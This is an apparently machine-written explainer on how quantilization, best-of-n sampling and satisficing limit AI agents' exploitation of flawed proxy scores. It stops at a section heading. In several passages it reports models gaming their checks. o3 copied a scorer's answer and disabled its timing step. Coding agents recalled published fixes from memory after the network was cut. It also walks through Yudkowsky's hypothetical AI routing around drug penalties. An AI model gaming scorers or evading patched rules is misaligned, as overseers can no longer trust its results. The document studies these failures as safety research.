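# Reducing optimization pressure to stop AI agents exploiting loopholes in constraints

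## Why agents find the gaps in a constraint

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a language model that edits a codebase until its tests pass. Developers can rarely write down in full what they want from an agent (the true objective), so they train or select it on something they can measure (the proxy score), which includes any penalties for breaking rules. The two usually agree, but where they differ, an exploit is possible. An exploit is behaviour that earns a high proxy score and breaks no written rule, but fails the true objective.

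Counting cheating as success can greatly raise an estimate of a model's abilities. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the longest software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

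The general problem is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the regressional kind, proxy and goal correlate imperfectly, so a basketball team drafted on height alone is not the best team. In the extremal kind, optimization pushes into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. In the causal kind, proxy and goal merely share a cause, and in the adversarial kind, the agent manipulates the proxy. Hard optimization is not always harmful. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), it does little damage when the gap between proxy and goal is normally distributed, but when the gap has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's own, the very highest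 proxy scores are bad for the goal.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, expects that adding a rule against an exploit will fail to fix the problem. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, he supposes that an agent's decision criterion ranks X highest and that the programmers add a penalty they believe covers everything bad about X. The next-best option may well be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the agent tried the banned behaviour because it scored well, so similar behaviours probably score well too.

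Yudkowsky's main illustration is an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined over brain states. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power, and it starts planning to give people heroin, which is now among its options. The programmers catch the plan and subtract 100 points for any event that counts as the AI administering heroin. The AI gets slightly smarter and moves on to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the prohibited list, and it considers researching a new one. They penalize the forcible administration of any psychoactive drug, and it plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After they penalize persuasion, the AI goes back to helping landladies and all seems well. Eventually it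 becomes capable enough that nobody can edit it against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to flood themselves with their own opiates.

The agent maximizes throughout this story and never tries harder. In some of the middle rounds it only recalculates over options it already had, but whenever it misbehaves again after a period of acceptable behaviour, it does so because it has new options. In Yudkowsky's general version, the programmers add a penalty to the utility function, and the patched function produces acceptable behaviour until the set of available policies expands. A related page, *Unforeseen maximum*, distinguishes an AI's options during development from its options after a gain in capability, and uses "context disaster" for a failure that appears only with the latter. A long period of acceptable behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the penalties are right,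 because the agent may not yet have thought of an option they fail to penalize.

The argument has three preconditions. First, the agent's search must be able to find, when X is blocked, a similar X′ that satisfies the same criterion. Second, the domain must be rich. In tic-tac-toe, one can forbid the centre square and check that no other square works like it, but nobody can run that check on all the chemicals and tricks that work like heroin. Third, the agent must lack an exact specification of what its designers value. A chess program has one because the rules define checkmate, so it doesn't need an endless series of patches to identify which final positions are wins. Most human concerns have no such definition. Although "poisonous" is a single word, the set of non-poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape, and Yudkowsky doubts that a modest number of labelled examples would trace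 it.

An agent might still learn the purpose behind the patches. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that is banned from breaking white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, and proposes having it infer that it should leave vases alone. One commenter remarks that a child whose grandfather scolds him over a white vase does not conclude that he may break other things. But current language models can understand what a user wants and still pursue the score instead. In tests for METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 produced a plan to copy the scorer's own answer. When researchers asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference.

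Coding agents also supply a fairly direct test of what happens when someone closes a single route. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, gave three open-weight models 300 repair tasks from real software repositories and looked for attempts to retrieve the published fix instead of working one out. Then they cut off the network:

| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, share of runs | With network | Without network |
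|---|---|---|
| Any attempt to obtain the fix | 90.1% | 91.0% |
| Attempt through local version history | 19.8% | 38.7% |
| Attempt to reconstruct the fix from memory | 32.8% | 57.2% |
| Successful exploit | 79.2% | 34.0% |

Blocking the network cut successes by more than half. Nearly all the remaining successes came from memory, which no network rule can block. Language models judged the results, and in the runs without network access human annotators agreed with them on what counted as a success only 70% of the time, so the 34% figure is uncertain. An instruction to write an original solution, which listed the forbidden sources and ruled out loopholes in general, reduced attempts to between 9% and 14% across the three models. So instructions do sometimes work, and here a general one did far more than a narrow block.

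*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the same kind of movement from one route to the next, mostly on hard tasks, though one baseline model showed almost none of it. Both studies hold the model fixed, so they provide evidence about whether a blocked search moves to another route, but not about whether new capability restarts the cycle.

### Why the best permitted option sits on the boundary

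A small example with two variables suggests that the programmers in the heroin story keep missing a drug more because of the problem's geometry than because of bad luck.

A dispatch program loads a lorry with x tonnes of gravel and y tonnes of sand, and its proxy score is the total delivered, x + y. The road crosses a bridge that can bear at most 10 tonnes, so a load is safe if x + y ≤ 10. But the depot's scale under-reads sand by a tenth, so the program's actual constraint is x + 0.9y ≤ 10.

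No load strictly inside this limit can be the best one, because another shovelful would always score higher. The search therefore runs out to the boundary. There x = 10 − 0.9y, and the total delivered is

x + y = 10 + 0.1y.

Every tonne of sand adds a tenth of a tonne to the score, so the highest-scoring load is 11.1 tonnes of sand and no gravel. It is 1.1 tonnes too heavy for the bridge, which is the largest overload the faulty rule permits. With an accurate scale, all full loads would have scored the same. An error of one tenth in one coefficient was enough to make the program choose the worst permitted load. The program overloads the bridge every time, whereas a clerk who picked permitted loads at random would overload it one time in ten, by about 0.4 tonnes on average.

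The highest score does not always lie at the limit a rule sets. If customers never wanted more than 6 tonnes, the score would peak well inside the limit and the bad scale would do no harm. But designers usually write a rule because the agent could score higher by doing what the rule forbids, so the best score within the rule is usually at the limit.

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* makes the same point about larger spaces, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained ones to extreme values. In its example, an agent ordered to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. When the agent is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds subagents within that limit, which build more agents and flood the workplace again. John D. Cook describes a milder version in engineering. Writing about a rule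 of thumb in spacecraft design, he suggests that an optimum at an extreme point may result from something unrealistic in the model.

### Would anyone build such a system?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted the reasoning in a comment on Yudkowsky's page, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximize X with an ad hoc penalty for Y, "because that looks totally doomed". In his view, someone who wants something they cannot explicitly define has to build a system that does not maximize anything explicitly defined. He took Yudkowsky's argument as a reason to reject one family of designs, and he expected reasonable people to be working on others.

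Yudkowsky replied by trying to pin down their disagreement, asking whether advanced agents will take the maximum of anything over a rich space. He thought they would. He guessed that Christiano disagreed because of approval-directed agents, which choose the actions an overseer would approve of, and he bet that these would also turn out to maximize something once somebody spelled out the architecture. Alex Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, later argued on Christiano's side. He wrote that an agent that searches for plans a grader will rate highly has an incentive to find plans that fool the grader, and he blamed the design pattern rather than any intrinsic difficulty of alignment.

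Christiano's remark has not held up well as a prediction about what people would build, at least for coding agents. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) rewards its model for passing tests and tries to remove the dishonest ways of passing them. It used a dedicated "hack agent" to search the training environments for leaks, and the agent found many exploits that had not been seen during training and that the cleanup did not cover. It then patched these and repeated the search until the hack agent found nothing. *Maco-RL* (2026) likewise deleted version history, build files and spare copies of source code after its models had copied answers from such places. Deleting an option is more reliable than penalizing it, since an agent cannot use a file that is gone. Still, this is recognizably "maximize X except Y", and an empty search shows only that this hack agent found no further exploits. None of this counts against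 Christiano's other claim, that "maximize X except Y" is a poor approach.

### Optimization pressure and capability

When people say that an agent "optimizes harder", they could mean that it is under more optimization pressure or that it is more capable. Optimization pressure is how strongly selection or training favours high proxy scores. One can measure it by how far the agent's behaviour moves from a reference policy, a distribution of behaviour that the designers consider acceptable, such as human demonstrations or the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Capability is which behaviours a system can think of and carry out, and how well it predicts their results.

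The lorry example shows that optimization pressure is separate from knowledge of the available options. Choosing the heaviest permitted load instead of a random one is a matter of pressure. Suppose another program maximizes just as hard but has no information that the depot stocks sand. It loads 10 tonnes of gravel under the same faulty rule, and the bridge holds. Adding that information puts the bridge in danger, even though the pressure hasn't changed.

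In practice, training tends to increase both how often a system succeeds and the range of things it can do. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and a reward makes the successful ones more frequent. Each success then becomes a starting point for variations that the system would never have tried before. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls how the Go program AlphaGo Zero spent 40 days playing against itself. It rediscovered the corner openings that humans had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for openings that no human knew. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same optimization process produces both breakthroughs and exploits.

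Experiments that measure how harm changes with optimization pressure are therefore hard to apply to generations of models with different capabilities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measures how the true objective responds as optimization against a learned proxy increases. It excludes adversarial Goodhart because its models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy, and it notes that its scaling laws may break down once models are.

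### Four limits and a coding agent

If agents find gaps by searching hard, one response is to make them search less hard. Researchers have studied four main ways to do this. A quantilizer samples at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's behaviour, ranked by proxy score; best-of-n sampling, a related but more practical method, draws n attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one. A satisficer accepts any option whose score reaches a set threshold. A KL penalty reduces the reward during training by an amount that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from the reference policy. Early stopping ends training before the proxy score reaches its maximum.

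These limits act on different quantities, and each limit's guarantee depends on the quantity it actually controls, according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). None of them fixes the proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that lower pressure does not fix an unreliable reward signal.

One invented coding agent makes it possible to compare them. Its reference policy is a model that attempts a programming task with these results:

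| Behaviour | Frequency under the reference policy | Proxy score | Meets the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the tests | 79.99% | 0 | No |
| Solves the task honestly | 20% | 1 | Yes |
| Uses an exploit | 0.01% | 1.5 | No |

The score of 1.5 reflects the fact that real exploits can outscore honest work. In one example from METR's 2025 post, o3 was asked to write fast code for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled the step that let the scorer measure the running time, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. Where a scorer caps results at 1, an exploit can only tie with an honest solution. The frequency of one in 10,000 is on the low side. METR caught o3 exploiting the scoring in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, though o3 had already been through reinforcement learning and is not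 a reference policy in the sense used here.

The reference policy earns an average proxy score of 0.20015, of which the exploit contributes 0.00015. Developers who read a thousand of its attempts would probably never see the exploit, so nothing would prompt them to write a rule against it. A maximizer that knows the three scores chooses the exploit every time, because it scores 1.5 and an honest solution scores 1. It would do the same if the exploit scored 1.001. The maximizer's average proxy score is 1.5, but its rate of honest solutions is zero, compared with 20% for the reference policy.

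The amplification factor of a behaviour is its probability under the optimized agent divided by its probability under the reference policy. The maximizer's exploit has a factor of 10,000. Honest solutions would have a factor of only 5, even if an agent solved the task honestly every time.

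## Quantilization and best-of-n sampling

A quantilizer caps the amplification factor of every behaviour, including exploits nobody has thought of. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's announcement post, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Such an agent could rank the actions a human trader might take by expected profit and pick at random from the top tenth, instead of searching for the most profitable action possible.

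A q-quantilizer uses a reference policy D, which assigns probability D(a) to each behaviour a, and a proxy score U(a). It sorts the behaviours by proxy score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their reference probabilities add up to q, including only part of the last behaviour's probability if the whole would exceed q. Then it samples from these behaviours in proportion to the probabilities it kept. With q = 1, it imitates the reference policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to behaviours that the reference policy sometimes produces.

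### The ceiling on amplification

The behaviours that survive the cut have reference probabilities that add up to q, and under the quantilizer they must add up to 1. Each survivor's probability is therefore divided by q, a behaviour on the cut-off gets less than that, and everything else gets nothing. So for every behaviour

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

where Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. The amplification factor never exceeds 1/q.

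Suppose each behaviour also has a hidden cost c(a), the amount by which its proxy score overstates its true value. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all behaviours. Replacing each Q(a) with its upper limit gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of the reference policy. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has an expected hidden cost at most 10 times that of the reference policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The step is valid only if no hidden cost is negative, since otherwise raising a probability could lower the sum. The bound holds even if nobody knows which behaviours are exploits or how they work. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely fine, whereas optimizing as hard as possible might mean selecting from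 only bad apples.

If the coding agent uses q = 1%, the top 1% of the reference policy's attempts contains the exploit (0.01% of all attempts) and honest solutions (0.99%). Dividing by q gives 1% exploits and 99% honest solutions. The exploit's amplification factor is 100, which is the ceiling, because the exploit lies entirely within the top fraction. The exploit scores 1.5 but is worth nothing, so its hidden cost is 1.5, and the expected hidden cost per attempt rises from 0.00015 to 0.015.

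| q | Honest solution | Exploit | Fails the tests | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 20% | 0.01% | 79.99% | 0.20 |
| 20.01% | 99.95% | 0.05% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 0% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1.05 |
| 0.01% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.5 |

The best setting is 20.01%, which discards only the failures. Each further cut in q raises the average proxy score and lowers the share of honest solutions. Developers who watch only the proxy score would see steady improvement until the agent does nothing but cheat. *Embedded Agency* warns that a designer can keep adjusting a setting like this and seem to get better performance until a failure that may be sudden.

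The guarantee also limits harm only relative to the reference policy. If the exploit deleted a customer's database and the damage offset the value of 10,000 honest solutions, the average loss per attempt would equal the value of one honest solution under the reference policy and 100 under the 1% quantilizer. Making a disaster 100 times more likely may be unacceptable even though its probability is still small.

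### Taylor's optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that quantilizers give the best worst-case guarantee available under certain assumptions. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates her theorems for what he calls a robust reward problem, in which true performance is the proxy score plus a reward I(a) that is hidden from the agent and may be negative. The agent also gets demonstrations, which are "k-adequate" if the hidden reward averages at least −k over them. The assumption is that a teacher who forgets to write something into the goal will still show it in the demonstrations. Each strategy is scored under the worst hidden reward that fits these conditions.

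If the hidden reward is never positive, then by the argument above a q-quantilizer earns at least its average proxy score minus k/q. No other strategy can guarantee more, because an adversary can put all the negative hidden reward on the behaviour that the strategy amplifies most. If the strategy amplifies that behaviour by a factor of t, it loses tk on average, while the demonstrations still lose k.

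A quantilizer with q = 1/t has the same worst-case loss as that strategy, tk. Neither gives any behaviour more than t times its reference probability, but the quantilizer gives the full factor t to the highest-scoring behaviours until the probabilities sum to 1, so its average proxy score is at least as high. A strategy that uses a behaviour absent from the demonstrations does worst, because the adversary can assign any loss to that behaviour without increasing the loss of the demonstrations.

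Designers cannot choose q from the theorem alone, because the choice depends on k, which they have to estimate. If k is 0.00015, as in the coding example, the guarantee is 0.9995 at q = 20.01% and 0.99 at q = 1%. If the designers can only be sure that k is below 0.01, the guarantee is still about 0.95 at q = 20.01% but falls to 0.005 at q = 1%.

Carey extends the bound to cases in which the hidden reward can be positive but never exceeds some amount c. The guarantee then drops by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 99c when q = 1%. The drop is large because the reference policy may have offset occasional heavy losses with a small hidden bonus it received most of the time, and a quantilizer can multiply those losses without getting the bonus.

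### When imitation or full optimization guarantees more

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that hidden rewards have an upper limit. Carey works out what happens under two other assumptions:

| Assumption about the hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Gains have a limit, losses do not | A quantilizer |
| Losses cannot exceed c, gains have no limit | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more |
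| Neither gains nor losses have a limit | Imitating |

If losses cannot exceed c, a maximizer guarantees the highest proxy score minus c, and an imitator guarantees the average proxy score of the demonstrations minus k. Carey proves that no strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these. In the coding example with c = 1.5, the maximizer guarantees 0 and the imitator 0.2. The maximizer would have the higher guarantee if c were below 1.3.

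The 1% quantilizer does worse than both here. The tests may be faulty, and attempts that fail them may have enough hidden merit to offset a loss of 1.5 on every attempt that passes. The reference policy would get both the merit and the losses, but the quantilizer never picks a failing attempt, so it would get only the losses. Its guarantee is therefore 1.005 − 1.5, or about −0.5.

When hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation is safe. Any other strategy makes some behaviour more likely than in the demonstrations and another less likely. An adversary can assign a loss to the first and a gain to the second, balance them so that the demonstrations look adequate, and then scale both up without limit.

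The assumption that suits quantilization seems the most natural one for a coding agent, because code that passes its tests can be vastly worse than the tests indicate but is seldom vastly better. The assumption fits badly when ordinary actions have large unforeseen consequences, both good and bad. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when the ordinary actions in the reference distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The good and bad consequences may cancel out across everything a human does, but a quantilizer can amplify the bad ones without keeping the good ones.

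### Choosing the reference policy

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected error. Human demonstrations could supply one, but only for tasks that humans can do. A more capable reference policy would cover more tasks but might also produce more exploits.

In a much simpler setting, a designer only needs to count the available options. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent whose sensors report inflated rewards in some states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. In one example, a robot's observed reward is inflated only in the shower, so a random choice among many high-reward places will probably avoid it. The agent's average shortfall gets close to zero when corrupt states are a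 small fraction of all states.

A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* objects that a superintelligence could generate thousands of trivial variants of one dangerous action and fill the top fraction of options with them. The objection holds if the agent lists the options itself and treats them all as equally likely, but not if the reference policy is a fixed record of human behaviour, because the variants would then share whatever probability humans gave that action.

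The same commenter suggests sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of above the 90th. Either way, sampling makes an action at most 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. In the coding example, skipping the top 5% would remove the exploit, since it outscores honest work, but this would not help where the two tie. It also doesn't improve the worst case in Taylor's theorem, where any action can carry the hidden cost.

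A quantilizer might also hand its task to a maximizer. MIRI answers that it will avoid doing so if such delegation is bizarre under the reference distribution. *Embedded Agency* is less optimistic, and notes that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points follow from the ceiling, since a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to build a maximizer as the demonstrators were. This is reassuring if the demonstrators almost never built one, but less so if they were programmers, who write optimizers all the time.

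The ceiling applies when an agent quantilizes once, over complete behaviours. If it quantilizes separately at every step, the factor can compound from step to step.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks in which the proxy score was deliberately flawed:

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy score | True score | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
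| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Minus one point per step taken | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopper | About 3,800 | Average forward lean | Time survived plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | In-game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

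For each quantilizer, he ranked the human playthroughs by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q. He reported results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each value. He compared these with a network that imitated all the playthroughs and with a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy score.

In all three tasks, the maximizers earned high proxy scores but low true scores, and the quantilizers beat them. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger q were only barely better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The imitator therefore beat the maximizer in those two tasks too, so the quantilizers' better results than the maximizer there are not evidence for quantilization in particular.

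Theory had suggested that quantilizers would do best in Video Pinball instead. It is the only one of the three tasks in which hidden rewards have an upper limit, because trapping the ball can only lose points, and so the only one in which a quantilizer has a guarantee. Carey identifies two possible sources of error. The networks are trained on only a sample of the distribution of human play, and they only approximate the quantilizer they are meant to copy. The sample may matter a good deal, since at q = 0.01 the top fraction contains only about 38 playthroughs in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

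Another advantage of Hopper was that leaning forward correlated with good performance among the human players, so the playthroughs with the highest proxy scores were also better ones. Designers can check for this correlation before training if they can measure the true score on a sample of demonstrations.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a short output?

One objection to quantilizers is that they are effectively maximizers with limited output. On this view, a q-quantilizer scores about as well as a maximizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits (about 6.6 for q = 1%), give or take a constant number of bits. Alignment researchers had already considered confining an AI to a narrow output channel and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea, so by this argument quantilization is no better.

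The first half of the argument concerns the maximizer. Fewer than 2^(b+1) strings are at most b bits long, so if the reference policy favours short strings, the best of them has a reference probability of very roughly 2^(−b). A quantilizer whose q is slightly smaller than that probability can pick only this string or one that scores at least as well.

The other half of the argument starts with the quantilizer. A fixed pseudo-random generator can produce a long list of strategies sampled from the reference policy. About one in 2^b of them belongs to the top fraction q, so the first such strategy probably appears within a small multiple of 2^b entries. Writing down its position takes about b bits. A maximizer with slightly more than b bits can therefore specify that strategy, and the strategy it chooses will score at least as well.

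This argument compares agents by proxy score, but two agents with equal proxy scores can pose very different risks. For example, a plan might take 20 bits to describe even though humans would carry it out only one time in a billion. If that plan has the highest score, a maximizer with 20 bits of output always chooses it. With human behaviour as its reference policy, a quantilizer with q = 2^(−20) (about one in a million) chooses it at most about one time in a thousand.

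The two agents match only if behaviours with short descriptions are also likely under the reference policy, as they would be if the policy generated random computer programs. Some short programs may be powerful optimizers, so the argument is a good reason not to use such a reference policy, but it doesn't show that quantilizing human behaviour is futile.

Even with a code matched to the reference policy, a maximizer with a bit limit and a quantilizer carry different risks. In that code, an honest solution to the programming task takes 2.3 bits to name and the exploit takes 13.3. A maximizer limited to 6.6 bits could not express the exploit, whereas the corresponding quantilizer would use it 1% of the time. With a limit of 14 bits, the maximizer would always use it.

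### Best-of-n sampling

Exact quantilization is impractical for language models because nobody can sort everything a model might write. Best-of-n sampling requires only drawing n attempts, scoring them, and keeping the one with the highest score.

Like quantilization, best-of-n sampling caps the amplification factor, in this case at n. An attempt must be among the n draws to be selected, and the chance of that is at most n times its reference probability. Taylor's bound on hidden cost therefore applies with n in place of 1/q.

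With n = 100, the coding agent uses the exploit whenever at least one of its 100 attempts contains it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9999^100, or just under 1%, which is nearly the same as for the quantilizer with q = 1%.

| n | Honest solution | Exploit | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.01% | 79.99% |
| 10 | 89.2% | 0.1% | 10.7% |
| 35 | 99.6% | 0.35% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% | under 0.01% |
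| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% | under 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | under 0.01% |

The KL divergence from the reference policy is easy to derive if no two attempts tie. Let u be the percentile of an attempt in the proxy ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of n draws lies at or below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n·u^(n−1), and this is also the amplification factor at percentile u. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the highest of n draws, ln u averages −1/n, so

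KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100 this comes to 3.6 nats. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as an upper bound, and ties like those in the coding example make the actual divergence smaller.

Without ties, a quantilizer with q = 1% makes everything in its top 1% exactly 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 has a lower divergence but a slightly lower proxy score. The quantilizer's choices average the 99.5th percentile and those of best-of-100 the 99th, because the best of 100 draws falls outside the top 1% more than a third of the time. This is consistent with Taylor's quantilizer theorem, which implies that the quantilizer scores at least as well as any method that amplifies probabilities by at most 100, including best-of-100.

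Recent theory suggests that best-of-n is close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the highest average reward that any policy can reach at a given divergence. The policy that reaches it multiplies the reference probability of each output by an exponential function of its reward and then rescales. This policy's reward and divergence, and therefore the limit, can be estimated before training from reference samples alone.

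They estimated the limit with 10,000 samples per prompt on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering provocative questions safely. Best-of-n was on or near the limit for every n from 1 to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, were well below it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good training settings. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* makes the same comparison mathematically, deriving how far best-of-n diverges from the optimal policy per token as outputs grow very long, while allowing each token to depend on earlier ones.

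In these experiments, the reward is the proxy score that the method optimizes. Being near the limit means that best-of-n raises this score about as much as its divergence permits. If an exploit is the quickest way to raise the score, best-of-n will favour the exploit just as efficiently. It is also compute-intensive, since it generates n attempts for every answer.

### Choosing n

In the coding example, the share of honest solutions peaks at n = 35 and then declines. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. With more candidates, the selected candidate is more likely to be one whose score is too high.

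They state that, as n grows, the true score either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once. This would make the best n easy to find, but the claim seems to need an extra condition. If a behaviour even rarer than the exploit had a higher proxy score and a very high true score, the true score would rise, fall as the exploit was selected more often, and rise again at very large n. The claim is guaranteed to hold only if the true score changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking.

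The HedgeTune method takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and calculates the n at which the true score stops rising. It can also tune two softer variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability rising exponentially with its score at a rate λ. In the coding example with n = 10,000, setting λ = 5 cuts the exploit from 63% of choices to about 0.6%, but 2.6% of choices are then failures. Best-of-Poisson varies the number of draws at random around a chosen average. If proxy scores are spread evenly, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the optimal policy's at the same average reward.

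In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the true score fall as the proxy score rose within the top 5%. From about n = 50, a well-tuned soft best-of-n earned around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on preference labels from a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the true scores. Up to a quarter of the labels were wrong. Tuning stopped the search at the peak true score when overoptimization appeared. If the true score fell from the start as the proxy score rose, the best choice was to leave the reference policy unchanged.

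Calibration works only if the sample contains the exploits. A sample of 1,000 attempts by the coding agent would contain no exploit about nine times out of ten. The true score would then appear to keep rising with n, and HedgeTune would give no reason to stop increasing n.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Developers can also leave n large and lower the scores of answers that look unusual. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) assume that a reward model, a network trained to score answers, is reliable on typical answers and unreliable on unusual ones. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A poor prediction means the answer is probably unfamiliar, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the prediction error from the answer's score.

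They tested this on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with n up to 512. The second network saw only answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BBH-Hard contains mostly non-mathematical reasoning. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
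| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, the best results came from picking the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model, so the reward model was making the choice worse. With a reward model that poor, increasing n only makes the results worse, and the penalty helps mainly by overriding the reward model's scores.

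In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. Adding the penalty moved it down to 996th and moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Familiarity includes format, so the wrong answer was easy to catch partly because it ignored the required format. An exploit that resembles ordinary work would be harder to catch. For example, many coding agents in the repair experiments of Ludwig and colleagues recited published fixes from memory, which produces code that looks entirely normal.

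The networks that predicted the reward model's features most closely gave lower accuracy at n = 512 than simpler ones, apparently because they also predicted the features of strange answers well and so were worse at detecting those answers.

Another option is to penalize the whole distribution of selected answers. Yu and colleagues describe a method by Audrey Huang and others that does this by limiting chi-squared divergence, which is the average amplification factor under the new policy minus one. The method's accuracy does not fall as n grows, but it rarely beats the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones.

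Averaging several reward models reduces errors in the score more directly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from an imperfect reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models, provided that the models' errors cancel out on average. If all the models overrate the same exploit, averaging does not correct the error.

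## Satisficing: accepting a good enough result

With a quantilizer or best-of-n sampling, designers decide how strongly to select and take whatever score results. With a satisficer, they decide what score is good enough, and the agent may stop searching once it gets there. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people often settle for an acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. AI researchers have applied the word to three rather different designs:

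| Design | Rule | Effect on the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capped utility | Maximize the expected score, counting nothing above a cap | It picks whatever is most likely to reach the cap |
| Expected-score threshold | Accept any plan whose expected score reaches the threshold | It may pick honest work or the exploit, if both qualify |
| Sampling until a pass | Draw attempts from the reference policy until one reaches the threshold | It usually returns an honest solution, if one exists |

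### A capped score still leaves something to maximize

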